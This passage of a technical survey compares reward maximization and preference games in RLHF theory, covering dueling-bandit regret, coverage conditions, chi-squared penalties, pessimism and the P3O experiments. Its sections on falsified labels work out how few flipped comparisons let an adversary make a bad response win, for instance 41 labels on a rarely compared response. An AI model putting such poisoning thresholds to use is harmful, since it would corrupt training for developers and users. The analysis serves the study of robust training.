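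Later work measures performance the same way. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) considers preferences that change over time, such as film tastes that vary by the hour. It compares the learner with the option that has the highest average win rate over all rounds, and proves that the best achievable regret grows like K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for K options and T rounds. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) finds nearly the same rate when the learner compares several options at once and sees only the favourite. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) defines the minimax winner in hindsight, from the sum of all the preference tables that appeared.

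These rates favour the game. Leaving constants aside, the regret per round after a million rounds is about 0.001 for the method of Dudík and colleagues, but about 0.01 when the goal is the highest average win rate. Saha and colleagues explain that finding the option with the best average may require comparisons with options that the learner already knows to be poor. However, the two kinds of regret measure different things, and the game's advantage is in lower regret from exploration, not in resistance to deliberately false labels.

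### False answers during training

A no-regret method gives some protection if only a few answers are false. Take the self-play argument for SPO, in which no rival's expected total against the learner's policies exceeds T/2 + Reg(T) wins. Now suppose an adversary replaces the true preferences in C of the T rounds. In each of those rounds, a rival's true win probability can exceed the reported one by at most 1, so its true total is at most T/2 + Reg(T) + C. No rival therefore beats the average policy with probability above

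1/2 + Reg(T)/T + C/T.

More training shrinks the middle term but not the last one. If 5% of rounds have false labels, a rival might still win 55% of the time after unlimited training. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) similarly splits the regret of a dueling-bandit algorithm into the part due to deciding under uncertainty and the part due to false feedback.

Reward methods have the same kind of protection. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, protect their comparison-based method by running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for numerical rewards, against each other. They prove that the regret of the pair is the average of the two copies' regrets, so many guarantees for numerical rewards carry over to comparisons. The extra regret from false answers is then proportional to C.

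In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) study a stronger adversary, who sees the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it. They assume that a score based on d known features determines the preferences. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, because a false answer there would change its estimates most. Its regret grows like d√T + dC, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. The best earlier result they list for learning from numerical rewards with such features has the same form.

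The full bound also divides both terms by the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. The slope is 0.25 at an even split but about 0.01 where one response wins 99% of the time, so the bound is much weaker when some preferences are nearly unanimous. A refined version of the algorithm removes this factor from the main term but not from the term for false answers.

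### False answers in a fixed dataset

Most developers collect comparisons before training, so an adversary can inspect the whole dataset and choose what to falsify. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study reward learning when an adversary has altered a share ε of the comparisons. To find the scores that best explain the most consistent 1 − ε of the data, their method alternates between dropping the worst-fitting comparisons and refitting the scores to the rest. It then applies pessimism, choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable scores still consistent with the data.

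How quickly the error grows with ε depends on what the data cover. If the comparisons vary in every relevant direction, the error is almost proportional to ε, with an extra factor of exp(√log(1/ε)). Under weaker coverage assumptions, it grows like √ε or, with a simpler algorithm, ε^(1/4). When 1% of the data are false, the extra factor is about 8.6. Ignoring the other constants, this gives a bound of 0.086, hardly better than the 0.1 from √ε. The difference becomes substantial only when a much smaller share of the data is false.

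*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats false labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward. The paper proves that this method recovers the true reward as the data grow, provided that the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. An increase from 100 false labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million would fit this condition, but a constant rate of 1% would not.

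Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove bounds for both objectives in *SquareχPO*, so the two can be compared directly. In their model, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary source instead of the true preferences. They replace the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. A false label that contradicts a 99.9% prediction adds 6.9 to the logarithmic loss but less than 1 to the squared loss, so it has less influence on the fit.

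With unlimited data, both of their bounds grow like √α. The bound for reward maximization multiplies √α by the square root of the coverage coefficient of the policy the learner is trying to match. The bound for the game multiplies √α by a limit on how far rivals may move from the reference policy, then adds whatever the best rival could gain beyond that limit. The game needs a stronger condition because, as Huang and colleagues prove, data that cover one good policy are not enough for general preferences.

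The reward bound has a large factor of its own, e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. If the best response beats the worst 99% of the time, this factor is about 9,800. The game's bound has no similar factor because it is stated in win probabilities, which requires no conversion from errors in probabilities to errors in scores. The two bounds are hard to compare in size because their units differ, but neither objective has a better rate in α.

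The square root arises because false labels can be concentrated. If an adversary falsifies every label on 1% of the pairs, predictions for those pairs can be off by almost 1. The average squared error is then about 1%, and its square root is 10%. If the same number of false labels is spread evenly, each prediction is off by at most 1%. Zhou and colleagues assume that every label has the same chance of corruption, so they believe a better dependence on α is possible in their model.

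Searching for an equilibrium, instead of maximizing a single agent's reward, doesn't seem to change these rates. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study a different game from the preference game, in which several agents each have their own Bradley-Terry reward. The error is again almost proportional to ε when the data cover every direction, and it grows like √ε when they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it.

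### Raters who vote strategically

Raters may also lie to bring the policy closer to what they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one such rater can reduce average satisfaction almost to zero under an existing reward-based method, even though another policy would have brought it close to the maximum. In this worst case, the rater disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

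A method is strategyproof if honesty is always a rater's best choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Since the result covers any method that turns the raters' data into a policy, it also applies to training with a preference game.

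A partial remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each rater, take the median of the raters' weights for each feature, and use a pessimistic estimate of the resulting reward. Under further assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. This result requires each rater's comparisons to cover all the policies, not just the best one.

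Kim and colleagues use a different example for each objective to show how much a group can gain by lying. Testing both objectives on both examples shows that the objectives are vulnerable to different lies.

In the preference-game example, three groups each favour one of A, B and C and are indifferent between the other two. A's group has a share of one third plus 0.01, B's has one third minus 0.01, and C's has one third, so A narrowly beats both alternatives. C's supporters then falsely report that they always prefer B to A. This creates a cycle in which B beats A by a wide margin, while A barely beats C and C barely beats B. The minimax winner gives C most of the probability because the margin between A and B is so wide.

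In the example for reward maximization, 30% of raters rank the responses A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B. A wins under either objective. The 45% group then falsely ranks A last. The next table shows how often each policy gives B, the group's favourite, before and after the lie, assuming that all pairs are sampled equally often and there is no KL penalty.

| Lie | Preference game | Reward maximization |
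|---|---|---|
| C's supporters claim to prefer B to A | 0% → 94% | 0% → 0% |
| B's supporters claim to rank A last | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% |

### How many false labels it takes

Suppose a and b are equally good, and a bad response h truly wins 10% of its comparisons with either. A share d of raters always votes for h when it appears and otherwise answers honestly. The reported win rate of h is

0.1 · (1 − d) + d = 0.1 + 0.9d,

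which exceeds one half once d is above 4/9, or about 44%. At that point h becomes the Condorcet winner, and the minimax winner gives it every time. The learned win probabilities are then off by 0.4, and h's true win rate of 10% is exactly the worst that the uniform-error bound allows.

With equally sampled pairs and no KL penalty, the reward maximizer switches to h at the same point as the game. The average win rate is (0.5 + 0.9 − 0.9d)/2 = 0.7 − 0.45d for both a and b, and h overtakes them at d = 4/9, or about 44%. If a beat b 70% of the time instead, a's average would be higher and the reward maximizer would not switch until d reached 52%, while the game would still switch at 44%.

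These thresholds are high only because h is so obviously bad. If h wins honest comparisons with probability p, the game switches to h at d = (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). For p = 0.45 that is 1/11, or about 9% of raters, and for p = 0.49 it is about 2%. The switch does little harm if win rates reflect how good the responses are, because h is then nearly as good as the alternative. But a persuasive answer with a dangerous mistake might well win 45% of honest comparisons.

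An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can have a larger effect with fewer flips. In the version where a beats b 70% of the time and all three pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, making h the Condorcet winner requires flipping just over 40% of the labels in each of its two pairs, or about 27% of the dataset. Getting the reward maximizer to pick h takes at least as many flips, because the highest average win rate is never below one half, so h's average has to rise just as far.

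However, half as many false labels can still make the game output h about a third of the time. Flipping just over 40% of the labels between a and h, about 13% of the dataset, creates the false cycle from the earlier example, where the reward maximizer picks b.

An adversary needs far fewer false labels if people rarely compared h with alternatives. Suppose only 100 of 100,000 comparisons involve h, all against alternatives that are equally good. With honest labels, h wins about 10 of them. Flipping 41 more labels gives it 51 wins, and if the models are trained as though every label were honest, both objectives now select h. Those 41 labels are 0.04% of the dataset. If half of all comparisons involved h, the adversary would have to flip about 20,000.

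Flipping all 90 losses would make the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score for h infinite. The cap on win probabilities hardly helps the preference game, because h only needs a win probability above one half. Dropping the labels that fit worst may not help either, because the few honest labels about h now fit worst. Pessimism is a better defence, because it discounts a response with only 100 comparisons, however many it won.

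## Fixed datasets: how much coverage each objective needs

Pessimism also helps when all annotators label honestly, because training on a fixed set of comparisons can lead the policy to produce responses that rarely appear in the data. Reward maximization can offer guarantees with less coverage than the preference game needs, but only under the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Three coverage conditions

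Suppose both responses in every comparison are drawn from the reference policy μ. Let C(π) be the coverage coefficient from earlier, which is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses y drawn from π.

Single-policy coverage means C(π*) is modest for one good policy π*. All-policy coverage means the largest C(π) among the candidate policies is modest. If the candidates include every policy that always gives a single response, that largest value is 1/μ(y) for the rarest response y.

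Unilateral coverage concerns pairs. The data must show how the minimax winner π_MW does against every possible rival, but they need not show how rivals do against each other. Huang and colleagues define its coefficient as the largest value of

π(y) · π_MW(y′) / (μ(y) · μ(y′))

over all policies π and all responses y and y′.

In the earlier example of overoptimization, the reference policy gave three responses 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Suppose the first one beats the other two, so that the minimax winner always gives it. The coefficients are then:

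| Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Single-policy, for the best response | 1/0.49 ≈ 2 |
| All-policy | 1/0.02 = 50 |
| Unilateral | 1/(0.49 · 0.02) ≈ 102 |
| Every pair of responses | 1/0.02² = 2,500 |

Only about 20 of 1,000 comparisons would be between the best response and the rare one, and unilateral coverage depends on those 20. Unilateral coverage also implies all-policy coverage, because the rival can be any policy.

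### How a chi-squared penalty controls reward errors

Huang and colleagues ask what reward maximization can guarantee when the data cover some policies well and others badly. They replace the usual KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions are apart. The policy then maximizes

(average learned reward) − β · C(π).

χ²-preference optimization (χPO) is a practical method that changes one line of DPO. DPO scores a response y as β · log(π(y)/μ(y)). χPO adds the ratio to the log, giving β · (π(y)/μ(y) + log(π(y)/μ(y))), which amounts to using both the χ² and KL penalties.

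The argument for the chi-squared penalty has four steps.

1. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. It shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons.
2. Under any other policy π, the average error is at most √C(π) · ε. This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: averaging over π is the same as averaging over μ with weights π(y)/μ(y), and the mean square of those weights is C(π).
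3. The trained policy π̂ has the highest penalized learned reward. Its true reward therefore falls short of any other policy π* by at most √C(π*) · ε + β · C(π*) + [√C(π̂) · ε − β · C(π̂)].
4. Write x for √C(π̂). The bracket is εx − βx², which never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy has moved.

Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes the whole bound 2.25 · √C(π*) · ε, which depends on the coverage of the comparison policy but no longer on the coverage of the trained policy. So the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy.

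The KL penalty fails at the fourth step. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the loss of the KL-penalized method in the same way, into the reward error under the comparison policy and the reward error under the trained policy. With a KL penalty, the bracket becomes √C(π̂) · ε − β · KL(π̂‖μ). Suppose the policy always gives one response that started out rare. The possible error grows with the square root of that response's rarity, but the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01:

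| Starting probability | Possible reward error | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.14 | 10,000 |

Huang and colleagues give an example of how this affects a policy. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons, and the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 1/2, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but which is which isn't known in advance. The remaining probability goes to a response worth 0. Neither rare response appears in the data with a probability of about 14%, and the reward model may then mix up their values. If it does, the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With χPO's combined penalty and the same β, the policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and the safe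 response 99% of the time.

A stronger KL penalty would help in this case. At β = 0.14, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore build a more elaborate example in which DPO does badly at every β.

They also compared the two methods on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline after one and four passes through the data.

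| | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one pass | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| β = 0.05, four passes | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| β = 0.005, one pass | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| β = 0.005, four passes | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far less sensitive to a weak penalty, although at β = 0.05 it still got worse with more training. The theory also leaves a practical problem, since the best β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without that knowledge gives a bound that grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

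### A minimax winner that nobody can identify

For games, covering one good policy is not enough. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show this with a game in which each player has two moves. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | ? | 0.75 |

The data show every payoff except the one for bottom and left. The solution is top and left if that payoff is 0, and bottom and right if it is 1. The data cover both of these pairs, but no algorithm can distinguish the two games however much data it has, so every algorithm has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of them. Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in general. They also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, using a pessimistic algorithm whose gap shrinks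 like 1/√n.

This example isn't a preference game, because a preference game has to treat its two players symmetrically. That symmetry might conceivably have made the problem easier. Huang and colleagues rule this out in their Theorem 7.1 with an example that has four responses, A, B, C and D. All comparisons among A, B and C are ties. The reference policy never gives D, and there are two possibilities for how the others do against it:

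| Chance of beating D | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Always giving A is a minimax winner in World 1 because A ties with everything, and always giving B is one in World 2 for the same reason. If the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, both winners have a coverage coefficient of 2, which is about as good as coverage gets. But every label in the data is equally likely to favor A or B, so the data have the same distribution in both worlds.

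Suppose an algorithm chooses a policy that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities a, b, c and d. In World 2, a rival that always gives D wins with probability 1/2 + (a + c)/2. In World 1, the same rival wins with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/2, while a rival that always gives C wins with probability 1/2 + d/2. The stronger of these two rivals exceeds one half by at least their average excess, (b − c + d)/4. Adding the excesses from the two worlds gives at least

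(a + c)/2 + (b − c + d)/4 = (1 + a)/4 ≥ 1/4.

In at least one world, some rival therefore beats the policy at least 62.5% of the time. The best compromise is to give B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, and the strongest rival then wins exactly 62.5% of the time in both worlds. Huang and colleagues state a weaker limit, an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 when payoffs run from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a rival that wins about 53% of the time. More data doesn't improve either figure.

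To know that A is a minimax winner, a learner has to know that A doesn't lose to D, but the data contain no comparison with D. Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because it would treat A and B alike, since each might lose to D.

### What a fixed dataset still allows

The same paper gives a positive result for an iterative version of χPO. The method first fits a preference model to the comparisons. In each round, it samples an opponent's response from the current policy and rewards other responses according to their predicted chance of beating it. The update adds χPO's penalties for moving away from the reference policy and another penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

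For any limit C on how far a rival may be from the reference policy, the duality gap is at most about

(what the best rival gains beyond the best rival within the limit) + C/√n,

leaving out logarithms and an error that more unlabelled responses can reduce. The gap is therefore small if some rival that the data cover does nearly as well as the strongest rival of all. Not every policy has to be well covered. In the four-response example, however, D is outside every limit, so the term for uncovered rivals never shrinks.

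*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses explicit pessimism in the KL-penalized game. It warns that solving the learned game directly typically leads to severe overoptimization. Its algorithm keeps every preference function whose predictions on the data are close to those of the best fit, then picks the policy that does best in its worst case across all rivals and all the functions kept. The loss shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the size of the dataset and C measures how poorly the data cover the true solution paired with every rival. Searching over all plausible preference functions is impractical for a language model, so Huang and colleagues wanted a method that needs only ordinary regression.

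Real language models are unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions literally. The paper on general preference models cites earlier training runs in which the average ratio π(y)/μ(y) exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. It also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. C(π) is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so a policy that far from the source of its data would have a coefficient of at least 10^198.

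Such figures somewhat overstate the problem because they are calculated as if every response were a separate unknown, whereas a neural network generalizes from one response to similar ones. The coefficient in the pessimistic theorem allows for this by comparing prediction errors instead of probabilities. If all the preference functions that fit the data also agree about an unseen response, its absence from the data does no harm. But nobody has measured this version of the coefficient for a large model, and according to the paper, coverage will probably be too poor in realistic settings.

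### The cost of a more general model

Even with good coverage, errors in a preference model can be more concentrated than errors in a reward model. The best possible guarantee from Hosseini and colleagues is a duality gap proportional to ε · C. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned win probabilities over pairs from the reference policy, and C is the all-policy coefficient. They contrast this with an earlier result that when choosing among sampled responses by reward, the best achievable loss is proportional to ε · √C(π*).

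The paper's lower bound shows why the square root disappears for preference models. If a preference model is wrong about only one pair among K equally likely responses, that pair makes up 2/K² of all ordered draws. The model's error on the pair can therefore be εK/√2 even when its root-mean-square error is ε. With the same root-mean-square error, a reward model that is wrong about only one of the K responses has an error of ε√K on that response. With K = 100 and ε = 0.004, the error is 0.28 in win probability for the preference model and 0.04 in reward for the reward model.

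Every response in this example has the same coverage coefficient, K, so the example explains why the gap grows faster as coverage worsens, but not why the game needs the data to cover more policies. Theorem 7.1 establishes that requirement.

### What the Bradley-Terry assumption buys

The first of two replies in defense of preference games is that the reward guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and that assumption may be false. The four-response example depends on it being false. A and B tie, so under Bradley-Terry they would have equal scores and D would do equally well against both, but it doesn't in either world. The assumption lets a learner infer the results of comparisons that nobody made, and those inferences may be wrong if the assumption is false.

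There is some evidence against the assumption. The paper on general preference models notes that people's choices can be intransitive and that Bradley-Terry reward models typically predict only about 70% of human choices. It also compares a preference model and a reward model trained on the same data from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, the preference model picked the better answer 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On the other three parts, their scores were within 2 percentage points of each other.

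None of this shows how often real preferences are cyclic. An accuracy of 70% may only mean that raters disagree or make mistakes, which would limit any model. Cycles are also unlikely in reasoning problems, because a correct answer is better than an incorrect one whatever the alternatives. The preference model may just benefit from reading both answers side by side, which is a good reason to use one but no reason to doubt that a score exists.

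The other reply is that a small duality gap is a stricter standard than matching covered policies. In the four-response example, no policy limited to A, B and C beats always giving A. Always giving A loses only to D, and the reward guarantee does not cover responses like D.

Holding reward maximization to the stricter standard shows how much of the difference this explains. Suppose A and B have equal scores, D never appears in the data, and D's score is either log 9 above theirs or log 9 below. If D's score is higher, a policy that always gives A loses to D 90% of the time. If it is lower, a policy that always gives D loses to A 90% of the time. Mixing A and D equally is the best compromise, but it still loses to the better response 70% of the time in both cases. So even with the Bradley-Terry assumption, reward maximization can do badly when the best response may be missing from the data.

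It helps when the data cover the best response. If the chi-squared guarantee puts the policy's average reward within δ of the highest possible reward, then under the Bradley-Terry model this gap raises a rival's win probability by at most δ/4. No rival, whether or not the data cover it, therefore wins more than 1/2 + δ/4 of its comparisons with the policy. Covering one good policy is thus enough under Bradley-Terry, even by the game's stricter standard. Theorem 7.1 shows that this is not true for general preferences, so the stricter standard explains only part of the difference in coverage requirements.

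The game's standard can also be relaxed by considering only rivals close to the reference policy, as Gupta and colleagues do in their experiments. Huang and colleagues' bound for the game then reduces to about C/√n, compared with √(C/n) for rewards. On these terms alone, with C = 25, the game would need about 25 times as many comparisons for the same bound. But the reward bound also contains the same large factor e^(2R) as the bound for false labels, so it isn't necessarily smaller in practice.

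### KL-penalized games without pessimism

Several papers from 2026 seem to point the other way. They prove that a learner can solve a KL-penalized game from a fixed dataset without any pessimism, and with errors that shrink faster than before. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, use the simplest possible method, which is to fit the payoffs by least squares and then solve the penalized game as if the fit were exact. With a KL penalty of weight β, the duality gap is at most of order

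(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni/n,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. Here C_uni is a unilateral coverage coefficient that, like the one in the pessimistic theorem, compares prediction errors. Earlier guarantees shrank only like 1/√n.

The proof uses two facts. First, with a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the payoff error, which is the effect behind the earlier bound of e²/(2β). Second, in the preference game, a model that overrates y against y′ underrates y′ against y by the same amount. In the comparison of the learned solution with the true one, the errors on pairs where both sides have moved away from the true solution therefore cancel exactly. Only errors on pairs that include the true solution remain, and unilateral coverage controls those.

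Theorem 7.1 doesn't contradict this result, because Zhang and colleagues' assumptions exclude the four-response example. They assume that the true payoff function is among the candidates, that unilateral coverage holds, and that no policy gives a response the reference policy never gives. The last assumption removes D from the game, and the remaining responses all tie. If the reference policy gave D once in a million times, D would remain in the game, but the ratio-based unilateral coefficient would be about 2 million.

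The faster rate also depends heavily on β. The factor 1/β + 1/β³ is about 1,000 at β = 0.1 and about 2 million at β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is tighter than the older one only when n/C_uni exceeds 1/β⁶, which is a million at β = 0.1 and about 4 trillion at β = 0.008.

The guarantee also covers the penalized game, in which a rival is penalized for being far from the reference policy. A rival that always gives a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy has a penalty of 13.8 · β. At β = 0.008 the penalty is 0.11, so even a policy with no penalized duality gap could lose to this rival 61% of the time. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4, which is more than any rival could gain by winning every comparison, so the guarantee places no limit on this rival's win rate.

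### The game or the reference policy?

In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the 1/n rate to games with several moves, again assuming unilateral coverage. They attribute the stability to the reference policy, which they call an anchor. The penalized solution only reweights the reference policy, so a response that the reference policy almost never gives should remain very unlikely whatever the model predicts.

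How well the anchor holds depends on β. Training can favour one response over another by at most the factor of e^(1/β) given earlier, so the anchor is reliable only for responses much rarer than e^(−1/β), or one in 10^54 at β = 0.008. Reward maximization with bounded scores has the same kind of anchor.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, drop the requirement that one player's gain is the other's loss and still get a rate of 1/n, as long as the players act independently. The fast rate therefore does not require the special structure of a preference game.

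They also point out that checking ordinary unilateral coverage requires knowing the solution the learner is trying to find. Their version instead requires data on any one player departing from the reference policy while all the others follow it. A developer can check this condition, but the bound includes a factor of e^(m/β) for m players, which is about 485 million for two players and β = 0.1.

On this evidence, most of the protection comes from the reference policy and the coverage assumption. The game's symmetry also helps because it limits the pairs on which the preference model has to be accurate. But unilateral coverage still requires data comparing every response that any policy might give with the true solution's responses. Overoptimization arises when the policy reaches responses without such data, which these theorems rule out by assumption.

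Collecting new comparisons during training can fill the gaps, but self-play doesn't always collect the right ones. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard iterative method for the game can need exponentially many comparisons in 1/β. The policy and its opponent both stay close to the reference policy's usual responses, so neither produces the rare response that would expose the policy's weakness. At β = 0.008, the method has at least a 90% probability of still having a large duality gap after 900 billion comparisons in some examples.

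Online DPO has a similar problem with rare high-quality responses, so the difficulty isn't specific to games. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by training a separate explorer policy to find opponents in the parts of the game that the comparisons have covered least.

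## Training against a learned preference model: the P3O experiments

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a preference game resists overoptimization when a learned model replaces the raters. Two of the four authors, Christoph Dann and Alekh Agarwal, also worked on SPO. The team compared a game method with reward maximization, then added pessimism to both kinds of learned model. Before presenting the experiments, they show that the obvious way to add pessimism to a game goes wrong.

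### Pessimism that favours the unknown

Suppose there are three responses, y1, y2 and y3. The data leave no doubt that y1 always beats y2, but they contain no comparisons involving y3, so y3 could win or lose every comparison. The solution to the pessimistic game is the policy with the best worst-case result across all rivals and all preference functions that fit the data.

Let the policy give the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, with no KL penalty. Two worst cases matter:

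- The rival always gives y3, and y3 beats both alternatives. The policy wins only when it gives y3 too and the coin toss goes its way, so it wins c/2 of the time.
- The rival always gives y1, and y1 beats y3. By the same reasoning, the policy wins a/2 of the time.

Since a + c can't exceed 1, the smaller of these is at most 1/4, and only a = c = 1/2 reaches it. A rival that always gives y2 does no better against this policy. The pessimistic minimax winner is therefore (1/2, 0, 1/2), which gives a completely unknown response half the time.

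If y1 truly beats y3 with probability g, then y1 beats this policy with probability

1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · g = 1/4 + g/2.

The paper prints 1/2 + g/2, which must be a slip. At g = 1, y1 would win every comparison against a policy that outputs y1 half the time. The correct formula is 1/4 + g/2, so y1 wins at most 75% of the time and loses to the mixture if g is below one half.

Gupta and colleagues say that the pessimistic solution can be arbitrarily worse than a policy the data cover. An example with three responses can't show this, but one with more unknown responses can. By the same argument, if there are k unknown responses, the policy gives y1 and each of them equally often. With nine, the policy gives an unknown response 90% of the time, and y1 could beat the policy 95% of the time. A language model has far more than nine possible responses that no rater has seen.

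Pessimism about rewards usually avoids this by giving responses without data a low score, so the policy stays away from them. The difference comes from the opponent. Gupta and colleagues point out that pessimistic reward methods often compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent. For example, against an opponent that gives y2, y1 is sure to win, while y3 may lose. If the opponent could also give y3, a method based on Bradley-Terry scores would have to hedge in the same way, because the data put no limit on y3's score.

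### Restricting the rival

The remedy is to restrict the rival to policies that the data cover. In the example, the rival can then give only y1 or y2, and the best policy always gives y1. That policy might lose every comparison with y3, but no rival covered by the data beats it.

With more responses, Gupta and colleagues define coverage by how much the preference functions that fit the data disagree with one another. For any two covered policies, the average squared disagreement on their responses must be at most C times the average on pairs from the data. Policies meet this condition if none of them gives any response more than √C times as often as the data source does. With C = 25, a response that makes up 2% of the data could make up as much as 10% of such a policy's responses.

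Let π̂ be the solution of this restricted game, and let ε be the most that any two plausible preference functions disagree, on average, about pairs from the data. Lemma 3.2 states that against any covered policy π,

P(π̂ beats π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The proof has three steps, leaving the KL penalty aside.

1. The true preferences are among the plausible ones, so π̂ does at least as well in truth as in its worst case.
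2. No policy has a better worst case than π̂. In particular, π° doesn't, where π° is the minimax winner among covered policies under the true preferences.
3. In truth, π° wins at least half the time against every covered rival. Its worst case can be lower only because the plausible functions disagree, and the definition of coverage limits that disagreement.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Two win probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the squared difference is never larger than the difference itself, and the third step gives 1/2 − √(Cε) directly. Even without the factor, the guarantee requires the plausible functions to agree closely. At C = 25, it rules out a total defeat only if they disagree by less than one percentage point on average, or less than a quarter of a point in the printed version.

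In exchange for ignoring uncovered rivals, the method no longer needs unilateral coverage, and its guarantee resembles the earlier chi-squared guarantee for reward maximization.

### From the theory to P3O

Nobody can list all covered policies or all plausible preference functions for a language model, so Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O) replaces each set with a substitute that works with ordinary training.

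The first replacement turns the restriction on the rival into a penalty on its KL divergence from a blend of the reference policy and the policy that produced the data. A weight α sets the data policy's share of the blend. The penalty is much less strict than a ban. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often and α is 0.1. If the data policy never gives y3, the rival can't give it either. But if the data policy gives y3 one time in a million and splits the rest evenly, the blend still gives y3 12% of the time.

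The second replacement swaps the penalized rival for a moving average of P3O's own past policies, much as Nash-EMA does. The penalized rival has an exact formula, but using it requires the logarithm of an average, which a small batch of samples estimates with a bias. The moving average is never stronger than the strongest opponent, so this replacement makes the estimate more optimistic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing such an upper bound isn't equivalent to maximizing the original objective.

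The last replacement adds the pessimism. P3O keeps training the preference model while it trains the policy. Each step updates the policy to raise its predicted win rate and the preference model to lower it. A penalty of weight λ keeps the preference model's predictions close to its original ones on pairs like those in the data.

A calculation for a single pair shows what this does. Suppose the original model predicts a 90% win for a new response over an older one, and the pair comes up k times as often in training as in the data. If the model could adjust this prediction separately from all others, the new prediction q would satisfy

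0.9 − q = (k/λ) · q · (1 − q).

Gupta and colleagues used λ = 32 for summarization, which gives:

| How often the pair comes up, relative to the data | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 90% |
| 10 times as often | 86% |
| 100 times as often | 28% |
| 1,000 times as often | 3% |

Predictions backed by data barely change, but a win predicted from little evidence soon turns into a loss. A real neural network can't adjust each pair independently, so its corrections will be less precise.

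The pessimism also depends on the moving average, which makes the opponent lag behind the policy. In pure self-play, the win rate is always one half, so the preference model could not lower it. With the paper's update rate, the opponent reflects roughly the last 400 steps.

Gupta and colleagues also built a version of P3O called Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO). It replaces the preference model with a reward model and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn score differences into win probabilities. Everything else stays the same, including the lagging opponent, so PRPO doesn't simply maximize the learned reward.

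### A test small enough to solve exactly

The first experiment used only three responses, so it could use exhaustive search instead of the approximations. In the main case, y1 beats y2 55% of the time, y2 beats y3 72.5% of the time, and y3 beats y1 72.5% of the time. The true minimax winner outputs y1 45% of the time, y2 45% of the time, and y3 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues drew 500 labelled pairs from a source that produced y3 between 0% and 20% of the time, and repeated this ten times.

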